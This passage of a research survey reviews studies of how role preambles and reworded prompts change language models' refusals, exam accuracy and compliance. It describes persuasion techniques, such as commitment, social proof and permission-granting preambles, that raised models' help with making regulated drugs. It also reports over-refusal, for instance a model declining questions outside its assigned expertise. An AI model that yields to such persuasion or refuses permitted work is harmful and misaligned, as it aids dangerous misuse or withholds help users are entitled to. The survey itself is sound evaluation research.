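Part of this success may come from the test itself, because a model that can still see its stated intention may act in line with it. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the relationship broke down for sycophancy. It held for honesty and implicit bias, which they think training has fixed more firmly. Adding personas made the models' self-reports more reliable, in that they were more consistent between conversations, but not more valid, because it did not bring the models' behaviour into line with them.

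These findings favour the view that a role creates answers, at least when the role assigns a trait. A light role assigns none, and none of these studies isolated the answers it adds and compared them with the model's behaviour without the role. Some of those answers could still reflect the model's own dispositions, but researchers have no good reason to assume so until someone runs that comparison.

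### Asking for the behaviour itself

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on requests that users actually make, worded in many ways, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested. Models rarely refuse such requests, so this approach also reduces the need for a preamble. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used writing requests about issues in the Swedish election and found refusals in 0.9% of 146,350 outputs, ranging from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. On a separate set of political requests, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3. Newer models have since replaced several of these, but the rates are far below the 84% at which GPT-4 declined to give its opinion in 2023.

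The requests differ in kind, since writing an essay for a user doesn't commit the model to a view. The essays are useful for the same reason, because they show what users receive. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took a similar approach in part of their study of user biographies. They asked for texts of at most 50 words without asking the model to state a political identity, and three other models rated the stance of each text.

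Even a few refusals can matter if they fall mostly on one side. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of forecasts for the 2024 American election, Claude 3 Haiku gave figures for Donald Trump but declined to give them for Kamala Harris. Leaving out such cases favours models and topics that produce confident numbers, while using a role to get the missing answers would hide that the model treated the candidates differently. The Swedish study avoided both problems by counting refusal as a separate outcome alongside five degrees of support or opposition, so readers can see how often each model declined and what it wrote when it answered.

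## Accuracy and refusals on exam questions under a role

Researchers can only indirectly check the quality of the extra answers that a role produces on questionnaires about personality or politics, because these have no answer key. Exam questions have right answers, so researchers can see whether a role improves a model's answers or only makes it answer more often. To tell these effects apart, a study has to count refusals separately from wrong answers, which many studies don't do.

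### Two ways to score an exam

Suppose a model takes a 100-question exam twice, once without a role and once with one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Without a role | With a role |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 70 | 90 |
| Right answers | 56 | 63 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 56% | 63% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 80% | 70% |

The role raises accuracy over all questions by seven points and lowers accuracy on answered questions by ten. Both figures are correct, because

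*accuracy over all questions* = *valid response rate* × *accuracy on answered questions*

and the response rate rose by more than the accuracy on answered questions fell. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) calls the two measures "overall correct" and "correct given attempted", and combines them into a single score, their harmonic mean. In the example that score is 65.9% without the role and 66.3% with it, almost a tie.

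With the role, the model gives 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. It is therefore more useful without the role if a wrong answer does more than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good (7 ÷ 13).

As with questionnaires, the totals may not show changes in individual answers. If the role did not change the original 70 answers, only seven of the 20 extra answers were right, barely more than the five expected from guessing among four options. But the model could also have got 14 of the extra questions right and changed seven correct answers to wrong ones. In a study of social identities, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions the model answered under both. Large differences remained, so abstentions did not account for all of the lost accuracy.

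Most exams for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that declining is never the best strategy under this rule, because a guess might earn the point. A preamble that makes a model guess more often will therefore tend to raise its score, even if it has no other effect.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a case in which the two measures moved in opposite directions, though it used training rather than a preamble. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for admitting uncertainty as well as for being right. The model then declined 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%, while its accuracy over all questions fell to about 44%.

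### Early evidence for expert roles

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found that a role could change a model's exam results. They gave Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They asked the model which answer it would choose if it were an expert in that subject, in another subject from the same broad field, or in a subject from a different field. The model was most accurate as an expert in the subject itself and least accurate as an expert from a different field. In a simple gambling game, it also earned more as its character's age increased, up to 20.

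Refusals can't explain the exam result, because the researchers counted whichever of the four letters had the highest probability under the model as its answer. The experiment had no condition without a role, and its neutral comparison used light roles such as "person" and "average student". It therefore can't show whether the right expertise raised accuracy above the model's usual level or the wrong expertise lowered it.

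Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, pointed out this gap and tested nine models, none of them current, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with and without roles. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert role that matched the task improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, and often it made no difference. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the most successful models, improved on 37% of the tasks when the prompt named an expertise chosen for each question. Across all the models, each step closer between the expert's field and the task raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

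Irrelevant details sometimes had much larger effects. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour significantly changed its accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, with losses of almost 30 points in the worst cases. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they use the worst result among 12 names or six colours, so a typical name lowers accuracy by less. Even so, a researcher who finds that "an expert in physics" changes a model's score can't assume that the expertise caused the change.

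### The Wharton study

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give models an expert role. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested that advice on six models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a doctorate in the relevant field score about 65%. The second was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

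The researchers compared a baseline prompt with eight expert roles, in fields from physics to history, and three roles with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. Repetition matters because answers to hard questions vary a lot. A model that gets a question right half the time on average can easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% over 25 attempts.

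On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. Only the young child role produced a significant gain, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model. It may also be due to chance, since the study made dozens of comparisons. All three low-knowledge roles made o4-mini less accurate, and the toddler role also made GPT-4o less accurate.

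On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved accuracy for five of the six models, and the researchers found nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with all five expert roles tested on these questions. For example, the engineering expert role added 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8). The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

Matching the expert to the question did not help either. The researchers tested experts from the question's field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated one, and none of the three groups did significantly better than the baseline on GPQA Diamond. Comparing experts with a baseline is a stricter test than the one by Salewski and colleagues, who compared them only with other characters. The models were also much stronger than Vicuna, and may have had less to gain. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge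 at Wharton, the business school's publication, that personas matter less now than people assumed when language models first came out.

The study used a standard system prompt that described the model as a very intelligent assistant who follows instructions directly. If the baseline also included this prompt, the comparison shows only what an expert role adds to that description, and the role might help slightly more when compared with no system prompt at all.

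The results for low-knowledge roles are harder to interpret as a fault. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler role cut accuracy in four of the six models. A model that answers a chemistry question badly while playing a toddler is following the prompt, and the lower score doesn't mean it has become worse at chemistry.

### Refusals by the wrong expert

When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in a field other than the question's, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. GPT-3.5 had given similar reasons when it played a disabled or religious person, but here the role was a world-class expert. The instruction to have deep knowledge of one field apparently led the model to respond as if it had none in the others.

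The summary of the study from Wharton's Generative AI Labs doesn't specify whether these refusals counted as wrong answers, so it is unclear how much of any accuracy loss they explain. Suppose a model normally gets 60% of the questions right, but in the wrong role it refuses 42% of them and remains equally accurate on the rest. Its score falls to about 35% if refusals count as wrong and stays at 60% if the researchers leave them out. The same replies could therefore suggest that a mismatched role greatly reduces accuracy or that it has no effect.

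A more recent study reports both measures for a similar problem, where answers were missing because agents ran out of time or tokens. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested long professional profiles written as operating manuals for scientists and engineers. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash analysed biological data for 60 problems and had to stop after 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens. Over three runs, they solved 56.7% of the problems with a one-line "helpful assistant" prompt and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile, a loss of ten points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7).

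In the first run, agents without the profile solved 60.0% of all problems, compared with 48.3% for agents with it. Among the attempts that finished, the rates were 87.8% (36 of 41) and 87.9% (29 of 33). The long profile used tokens on every turn, so fewer agents reached an answer. Kassis warns that the nearly equal rates don't prove equal reasoning, because the prompt also affected which attempts finished. The agents with the profile may have completed mainly the easier problems. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that publishes the profiles, so the negative result went against the firm's interest.

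### Lower scores without any refusals

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report drops in accuracy that refusals can't explain. On MMLU they took whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability, as Salewski and colleagues had done, so the model could not decline to answer. In their main example, accuracy was 71.6% without an expert role, 68.0% with a role of about five words, and 66.3% with a detailed description of about 150 tokens. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

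The results cover five small, outdated models. Two of them, the R1 models, are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows MMLU accuracy with the default prompt and with a role matched to the subject. It also shows the average share of harmful requests each model refused on three safety tests, with the default prompt and with the role of a safety monitor. All figures are percentages.

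| Model | MMLU, default | MMLU, matched role | Refusals, default | Refusals, safety monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every model lost accuracy on MMLU, but the size of the largest losses is suspicious. On social science questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Hu and colleagues had no social science persona, so they used a "helpful assistant" rather than an expert for these questions. The same role lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects much less, from 74.2% to 68.0%.

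Forgetting facts can't easily push a model below chance. It seems more likely that the preamble changed the probabilities the model gave particular letters, regardless of the question. A model that would have written a sentence before choosing an option may have no strong preference among the letters A to D when the probabilities are read. Reading the probabilities rules out refusals, but users never see them. The smaller losses of one to three points in Qwen, Mistral and R1 Llama are more believable as effects on accuracy, and they are close in size to the changes in other studies.

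Hu and colleagues also tested longer answers with MT-Bench, which has ten two-part questions in each of eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the answers from 1 to 10. Expert roles that matched the category raised the ratings for writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information and science, but lowered them for coding by 0.65 points, for humanities by 0.20 and for mathematics by 0.10. The researchers conclude that roles help with tone, format and following the user's intent, but hurt when the answer depends on knowledge or strict logic.

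Ten questions are too few to support such a detailed division. The paper's main table also disagrees with its text in places. For Qwen on extraction, the table shows a gain of 0.20, while the text reports 0.65. The table's margins of error for individual categories are often around half a point. Averaged over all eight categories, Qwen's rating barely changed (7.56 to 7.53), Llama's rose from 7.23 to 7.46 and Mistral's fell from 8.74 to 7.16. Mistral's result doesn't fit a general rule that expert roles improve written answers.

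### A role that increases refusals

A preamble can also make a model refuse more often. The safety monitor description included instructions to look for potential harm, stay firm about dangerous content and avoid refusing harmless requests. It raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, from 53.2% to 70.9%, which is 14 more refusals on the 79 of its prompts that Hu and colleagues used. A version that only called the model a safety monitor produced about half that increase.

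The R1 models hardly ever refused a harmful request under any prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' extra training, which contained no safety examples and erased what the original models had learned about refusing. A role can apparently strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, but it could not restore one that training had removed.

Each model generally judged its own replies on the safety tests, which makes the exact rates less certain. The tests also contained only requests that a model should decline, so they can't be used to estimate how many harmless requests the safety monitor would also have refused, despite its instruction not to.

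### Newer models

On ordinary exam questions, an expert role has almost no effect on a recent model's accuracy. Kassis tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 questions from nine scientific tests and counted unreadable answers as wrong. The full profile for a matching profession changed average accuracy by −0.6 percentage points compared with the "helpful assistant" prompt (95% interval −1.5 to 0.2). Accuracy with the full profile was also 0.5 points lower than with its opening sentence alone, which only stated the role, and 0.3 points lower than with a profile for an unrelated profession. Matched profiles made each successful call 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive.

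Kassis found one large benefit from the profile, but it had nothing to do with expertise. On one of the tests, SuperGPQA, the service that ran the model often dropped requests with the short baseline prompt. On the first attempt, the model answered 54.0% of the questions correctly with that prompt and 71.6% with the profile. After Kassis resubmitted the failed requests, the figures were 71.4% and 72.2%. The generic and mismatched long prompts prevented the failures about as well, so the length or formatting of the text must have mattered. Counting every missing reply as a refusal would have made it look as if the role reduced refusals.

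Low-knowledge roles have also had little effect on some newer models. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models 1,568 school exam questions, from elementary level to A-level. The models, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5 4B and OLMo 3 7B Think, played six characters ranging from a kindergarten pupil to a university teacher. Their average accuracy in these roles was within 0.6 percentage points of their accuracy without a role. Even when questions were too advanced for the character, the models answered 81% to 90% of them correctly.

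By contrast, o4-mini, also a reasoning model, did worse in all three low-knowledge roles in the Wharton study. The prompts may explain the difference. Sarapat and colleagues' basic prompt only named the character's level of education, whereas the Wharton prompts for the two children described someone confused. But the models and questions also differed.

Sarapat and colleagues then told the models to reply "idk" to any question beyond the character's ability. On those questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 37.2% and Qwen's from 89.8% to 43.4%, while OLMo's hardly changed. They counted a reply with no identifiable option as wrong, so the drop includes the refusals they had asked for. Gemma also lost 12 points on questions its character should have been able to answer. Some of that loss may come from false refusals, but the accuracy figures don't separate those from mistakes.

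A role can also make a model lose marks by ignoring the required format. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, with and without that role. Each task included rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. With the role, strict compliance with these rules fell by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4, 29 for Gemini 3 Flash and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. An exam that accepts only a single letter also depends on the model following instructions, although these tasks were not exams.

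The same roles often made the answers look more expert. A judging model's scores for expert depth rose by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 38 expert roles and 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles made answers more structured and professional in tone but less readable and direct, and overall quality changed little. They worked best on requests for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. This may explain why expert roles remain popular despite poor exam results, since a user without an answer key can easily mistake a more professional tone for accuracy.

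## Borderline requests under roles and reworded prompts

A model that declines an exam question usually loses a chance to answer correctly. But it may be right to decline a request to explain how to make a controlled drug, or to hide a flaw in a scientific paper. If a preamble raises the compliance rate on such requests, the extra answers may be failures.

Many of these requests are borderline, meaning the right response depends on who is asking and why. A pharmacology lecturer and an illegal drug maker could type the same question. The model can't check who is asking, so it has to judge from the wording, and a preamble adds wording that the user controls. Researchers who want to know whether a preamble improves that judgement need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model has become better at telling the two apart if it refuses more of the harmful requests and no more of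 the harmless ones, but if it refuses more of both, it may only have become more cautious.

### What developers allow a role to change

OpenAI treats a role as an instruction, and the weight of an instruction depends on who gave it. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec has five levels of authority, and Mowshowitz found the same hierarchy in the current version.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
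|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers who build on the model, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | People who use the product, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Developers and users, even implicitly |

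A role can therefore lift some guidelines. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned it. No role can lift root rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI divides control. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Developers can therefore widen what a model does for users, within OpenAI's limits. Users have less power to do so and can't gain more by claiming it, because the application labels each message with its source. A user who writes that OpenAI has approved a request has still sent a user message. Quoted text has no authority by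 default, so pasting in an official-looking permission doesn't add any.

OpenAI also instructs its models not to let a message with less authority change how they interpret a rule with more authority. Such messages include commands to ignore earlier instructions, moral appeals and the model's own previous replies.

Under these rules, a model should ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one and follow the rest, so it doesn't have to refuse everything that follows a permission-granting preamble. If a prompt gives it a character who claims to have no rules and then asks a question about enjoying parties, the model could disregard the claim, keep the character and answer. It would need to refuse only if the question itself broke a rule.

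Calling a task a simulation has limits too. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level rule in the current text that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects must count as well. The rule matters more for models that can act, for example by changing files, than for models that only write in character.

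Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. In principle, a rule applies to whatever the model writes in any role, while an approach based on character depends on the model keeping its own values when it plays someone who doesn't share them.

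### Roles with a rank

Some roles give the model a position in a hierarchy. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, describes simulated conversations in which AI systems with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. Under rules like OpenAI's, a fictional rank should make no difference, because it gives nobody authority over the model.

A model playing an employee may comply because it predicts what an employee would do, and employees often obey. GPT-3.5 did something similar when it played a disabled person and declined to do arithmetic. Alternatively, the model may take the role as an instruction to be obedient in general. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a peer make the harmful request instead of a superior. If the subordinate still complied more often than usual, the role would have made the model obedient towards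 everyone. They would also need a condition without ranks, because a gap between bosses and subordinates could mean that subordinates comply more than usual or that bosses comply less. Roles can also make a model refuse more often, as the safety monitor role did.

### Persuasive wording

A persuasive prompt changes the appeal surrounding a request without giving the model a new identity. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, and each model reasoned before answering. The researchers asked the models for help making six regulated substances from different categories.

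For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of 3 models, 6 substances, 7 principles and 2 prompt types 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model rated each reply as a refusal, full compliance or partial compliance, meaning the reply named chemicals but withheld details such as quantities. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

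Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table gives both rates for each principle, in per cent, and the difference in percentage points.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt used | Control | Persuasive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model had already granted | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity | A close personal tie | 23 | 45 | 22 |
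| Social proof | A suggestion that others do the same | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour | 24 | 31 | 7 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases varied in size. Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the total, and the other six principles average about 12 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because each one's effect also depended on its wording.

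Commitment had a large effect even though OpenAI tells its models not to let their earlier replies influence how they read the rules. Gupta similarly got a run of refusals from Claude Haiku 4.5 in a shared session, where earlier refusals seem to have made further ones more likely.

The 35.3% baseline comes from substances that the researchers chose because, in a pilot, the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. It is therefore not a general estimate of how often these models help people make drugs. Effects are easiest to detect with such substances, and persuasion would probably add less to a request that a model almost always refuses. The ratings measured how specific a reply was, so a highly rated reply could still be wrong.

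This experiment tested persuasion rather than personas. In the examples that Meincke and colleagues published, the prompts for four of the principles cast the model as a student in both the control and the persuasive version, so the difference between the two can't be due to the role. The control prompts do allow a loose comparison. The control for commitment was the bare request, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. Of the four controls with a student role, three had much lower rates (19%, 23% and 25%) and one had a higher rate (57%). These prompts differ in more than the role, so they can't show that it lowered compliance, but they give no sign that a role alone raises it.

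The rates also depend on the setting. For the control prompts, which lack the persuasive element, they range from 19% to 57%. This 38-point spread is more than twice the 16 points that persuasion added on average.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

An earlier experiment by the same group found a much larger effect. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a now superseded model, in 28,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

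Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2026 partly to reasoning models, which they consider more resistant, and partly to the requests, because the earlier study had asked the model to insult the user, which is easier to agree to than a request about drugs.

However, the 2025 study tested requests for instructions to make restricted substances as well as requests for insults. The rates that Meincke and colleagues published for the insults average 28% without persuasion and about 68% with it. If each kind of request made up half of the conversations, the rates for the restricted substances must have been about 39% and 76%. Persuasion would then have added about 38 points for the substances and about 40 for the insults, so the milder request explains very little of the difference between the two studies.

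Better resistance in the newer models could plausibly explain the drop from 38 points to 16, but the substances and prompts also changed. Giving the 2026 prompts to GPT-4o mini would show how much of the drop is due to the models. Without that test, the two studies show only that persuasion still worked on three newer models from three companies, even though they reasoned before answering and some noted in their reasoning that the user was flattering them.

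### Asking about an act instead of asking for it

Rewording can also make models much less likely to help. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) studied requests for help with fabricating data, plagiarism and other breaches of research integrity, using SciIntBench, a collection of 270 research scenarios. Each scenario has four versions of an improper request, ranging from overt to covert, and one benign request about the same situation.

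The eight models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, most of which now have successors. With no added instructions, they refused 85% of the most overt requests but only 33% of the most covert ones.

Meguimtsop and Acuna then looked for features of a request that affect refusal. They chose four features, selected 50 improper requests for each, and had Claude Fable 5.1 change only that feature while keeping the misconduct the same. Claude refused to rewrite 40 of the 200 requests. Of the 160 it rewrote, the researchers kept the 116 in which the intended feature had changed and the other important ones had not. They gave the original and rewritten versions to all eight models. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with the change in percentage points and its 95% interval.

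| Change to the request | Requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the act is acceptable | 32 | 52.0 | 88 | +36 (29.7 to 42.2) |
| State the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49 | 65 | +16 (10.6 to 21.9) |
| State the requester's personal motive | 39 | 55 | 63 | +8 (3.5 to 12.2) |
| Replace the aim of misleading people with improving the document | 13 | 44.2 | 41 | −3 (−9.6 to 5.8) |

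The researchers also compared existing requests that differed in these features, holding the type of misconduct, the explicitness and the requester's intent constant. The refusal rate was about 33 points higher for questions about acceptability, 9 points higher when the request stated the hidden facts, 7 points higher when it stated a motive, and 7 points lower when the stated aim was a better document. All four differences were in the same direction as in the experiment, so it is less likely that some other change introduced by the rewriting caused the experiment's results.

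The interval for the largest effect is probably too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if the 256 pairs of replies (32 requests to eight models) were independent, but replies to the same request tend to be similar. Still, a much wider interval around 36 points would exclude zero. The result may not hold for the most blatant requests, since those were probably the ones Claude refused to rewrite.

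The meaning of "refusal" is a bigger problem. Meguimtsop and Acuna had a judging model decide whether each reply refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct, so it probably counted a plain "no, that would be misleading" as a refusal. But that reply is a complete answer when the user asked whether an act is acceptable. The increase from 52% to 88% therefore shows that models seldom approve of misconduct or help with it when someone asks for their opinion. It doesn't show that they became less willing to answer.

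### Why wording can move refusals either way

This is partly because a new wording can change the task. If a user asks for a misleading paragraph, the model must either help by writing it or stay safe by declining. If the user instead asks whether the paragraph would be acceptable, an honest "no" is both helpful and safe. Meguimtsop and Acuna cite 2023 research on jailbreaks in which Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt identified conflicts between helpfulness and safety as one weakness of safety training.

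They also found that safety training may not carry over to situations it didn't cover. Many covert requests resemble ordinary work. For instance, a user may ask for a shorter description of a study's methods that leaves out the use of synthetic images. A model may treat this as a routine request to shorten text, even though the omission would mislead readers.

Wording also gives the model information about the request. When a misconduct request stated the hidden facts or the user's motive, the wrongdoing became clearer and refusals rose. Compliance rose when a drug request mentioned a personal tie or suggested that many people ask the same thing, which made it seem more normal. Both kinds of rewording add context, so the direction of the effect depends on what the context implies about the request rather than how much there is.

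The model usually can't verify this context. A cautious policy would therefore give more weight to details that make a request look worse, which people have little reason to invent, than to details that make it look better. The persuasion results suggest that the three models gave the favourable details too much weight.

Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn such responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat members of their own group more leniently. Training on human feedback may strengthen the habit by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. They consider this the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

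The same reasoning applies to opening statements that give the model permission to do anything. A claim that the rules don't apply might make a request look acceptable, but it can also suggest that the user expects the model to object. Developers may have trained their models to recognise well-known wordings, and Xie and colleagues found that mainstream models already blocked most "do anything" prompts.

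### Better judgement or more caution?

To test whether the models complied because they failed to notice the misconduct, Meguimtsop and Acuna also asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether fulfilling a request would breach research standards. The models identified 92% of the improper requests, including 91% of the most covert ones. Yet they carried out 66% of the most covert requests they identified as misconduct. Compliance across all the improper requests a model identified ranged from 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% for GPT-4o.

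The researchers conclude that failure to recognise misconduct can't fully explain the compliance. They add that a judgement in one conversation doesn't prove that the model recognised the problem while writing its reply in another.

The benign requests suggest a further explanation. When asked to judge, the models wrongly labelled about a quarter of them as misconduct, but they refused only 2% when simply asked to help. A direct question about misconduct seems to make models more suspicious of every request. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates this kind of suspicion from the ability to tell the two sorts of request apart:

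*d′* = *z*(share of improper requests flagged or refused) − *z*(share of benign requests flagged or refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model distinguishes the two sorts better. If a model only lowers its threshold for flagging, it flags more of both sorts and its *d′* stays the same. The table applies this formula to the average rates for the eight models. Its last two rows show the results with a system prompt that Meguimtsop and Acuna added, which either told the model to assess the request for misconduct before responding or reminded it of ten principles of responsible research.

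| Condition | Improper requests flagged or refused (%) | Benign requests flagged or refused (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the request only | 92 | about 25 | 2.1 |
| Responding, no added prompt | 58 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Responding after an assessment | 87 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Responding with a reminder | 86 | 4 | 2.8 |

By this rough calculation, the models distinguished improper from benign requests about as well when responding as when judging. Most of the gap between 92% and 58% could therefore come from a higher threshold for refusing a request than for calling it misconduct. A higher threshold is often sensible, because a model that refused everything it labelled misconduct would refuse a quarter of the legitimate requests.

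The most covert requests are an exception, because *d′* falls from 2.0 when the models judge them to 1.6 when they respond. The threshold therefore explains only part of the gap, and the models seem to use less of what they can recognise when they respond. Small differences in *d′* mean little, because the calculation combines eight different models and assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both sorts of request.

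Both system prompts raised *d′*, which suggests that they improved the models' judgement as well as making them more cautious. The benefit varied widely between models. When told to assess the request first, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 86% of the most covert requests, up from 8.5%, but Llama 4 Maverick refused only 31.1%, up from 5.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B only 44.8%, up from 4.1%.

Whether such a prompt is worthwhile depends on how common improper requests are. The instruction to assess first raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points for improper requests and 4 points for benign ones. In SciIntBench, where four requests in five are improper, it therefore adds far more correct refusals than false ones. If fewer than about 12% of requests were improper, it would add more false refusals than correct ones (0.12 × 29 ≈ 0.88 × 4). The reminder raised the two rates by 28 and 2 points, so its break-even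 share is about 7%. A developer might still use either prompt below these shares if helping with misconduct does more harm than turning away an honest researcher.

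## What changes inside a model that is given a role

Response rates and exam scores show that a role changes what a model writes, but not how. One model might refuse a question because it is staying in character, while another might refuse the same question because it recognises the prompt as an attempt to get round its training. To tell these causes apart, researchers have proposed theories of role-play and measured what happens inside models.

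### The assistant as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from what a language model computes. Given the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it assigns a probability to every possible next word:

*P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ)

A program picks one of the next words the model predicts, adds it to the text and repeats. In a simple assistant, the text begins with a hidden description of the Assistant character, and the most plausible continuation is what someone fitting that description would write. A user who assigns the model a role revises that description.

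A model starts writing before it has settled on one character. The prompt leaves open a range of characters, and each reply narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a player gives up and asks the chatbot what object it was thinking of, it names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

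This account predicts different effects for different preambles. A light role, such as a person taking a test, should raise the response rate, because people taking a test normally fill it in. That description fits almost anybody, so separate runs should produce different people with different answers. Xie and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which suppresses most of this variation, so their results can't show whether it occurs. A character with limited knowledge should fail at or decline questions beyond those limits. A character said to have no rules should answer everything, including the harmless questions that the Assistant declines, and should give more extreme answers, because rule-breakers in fiction are rarely moderate.

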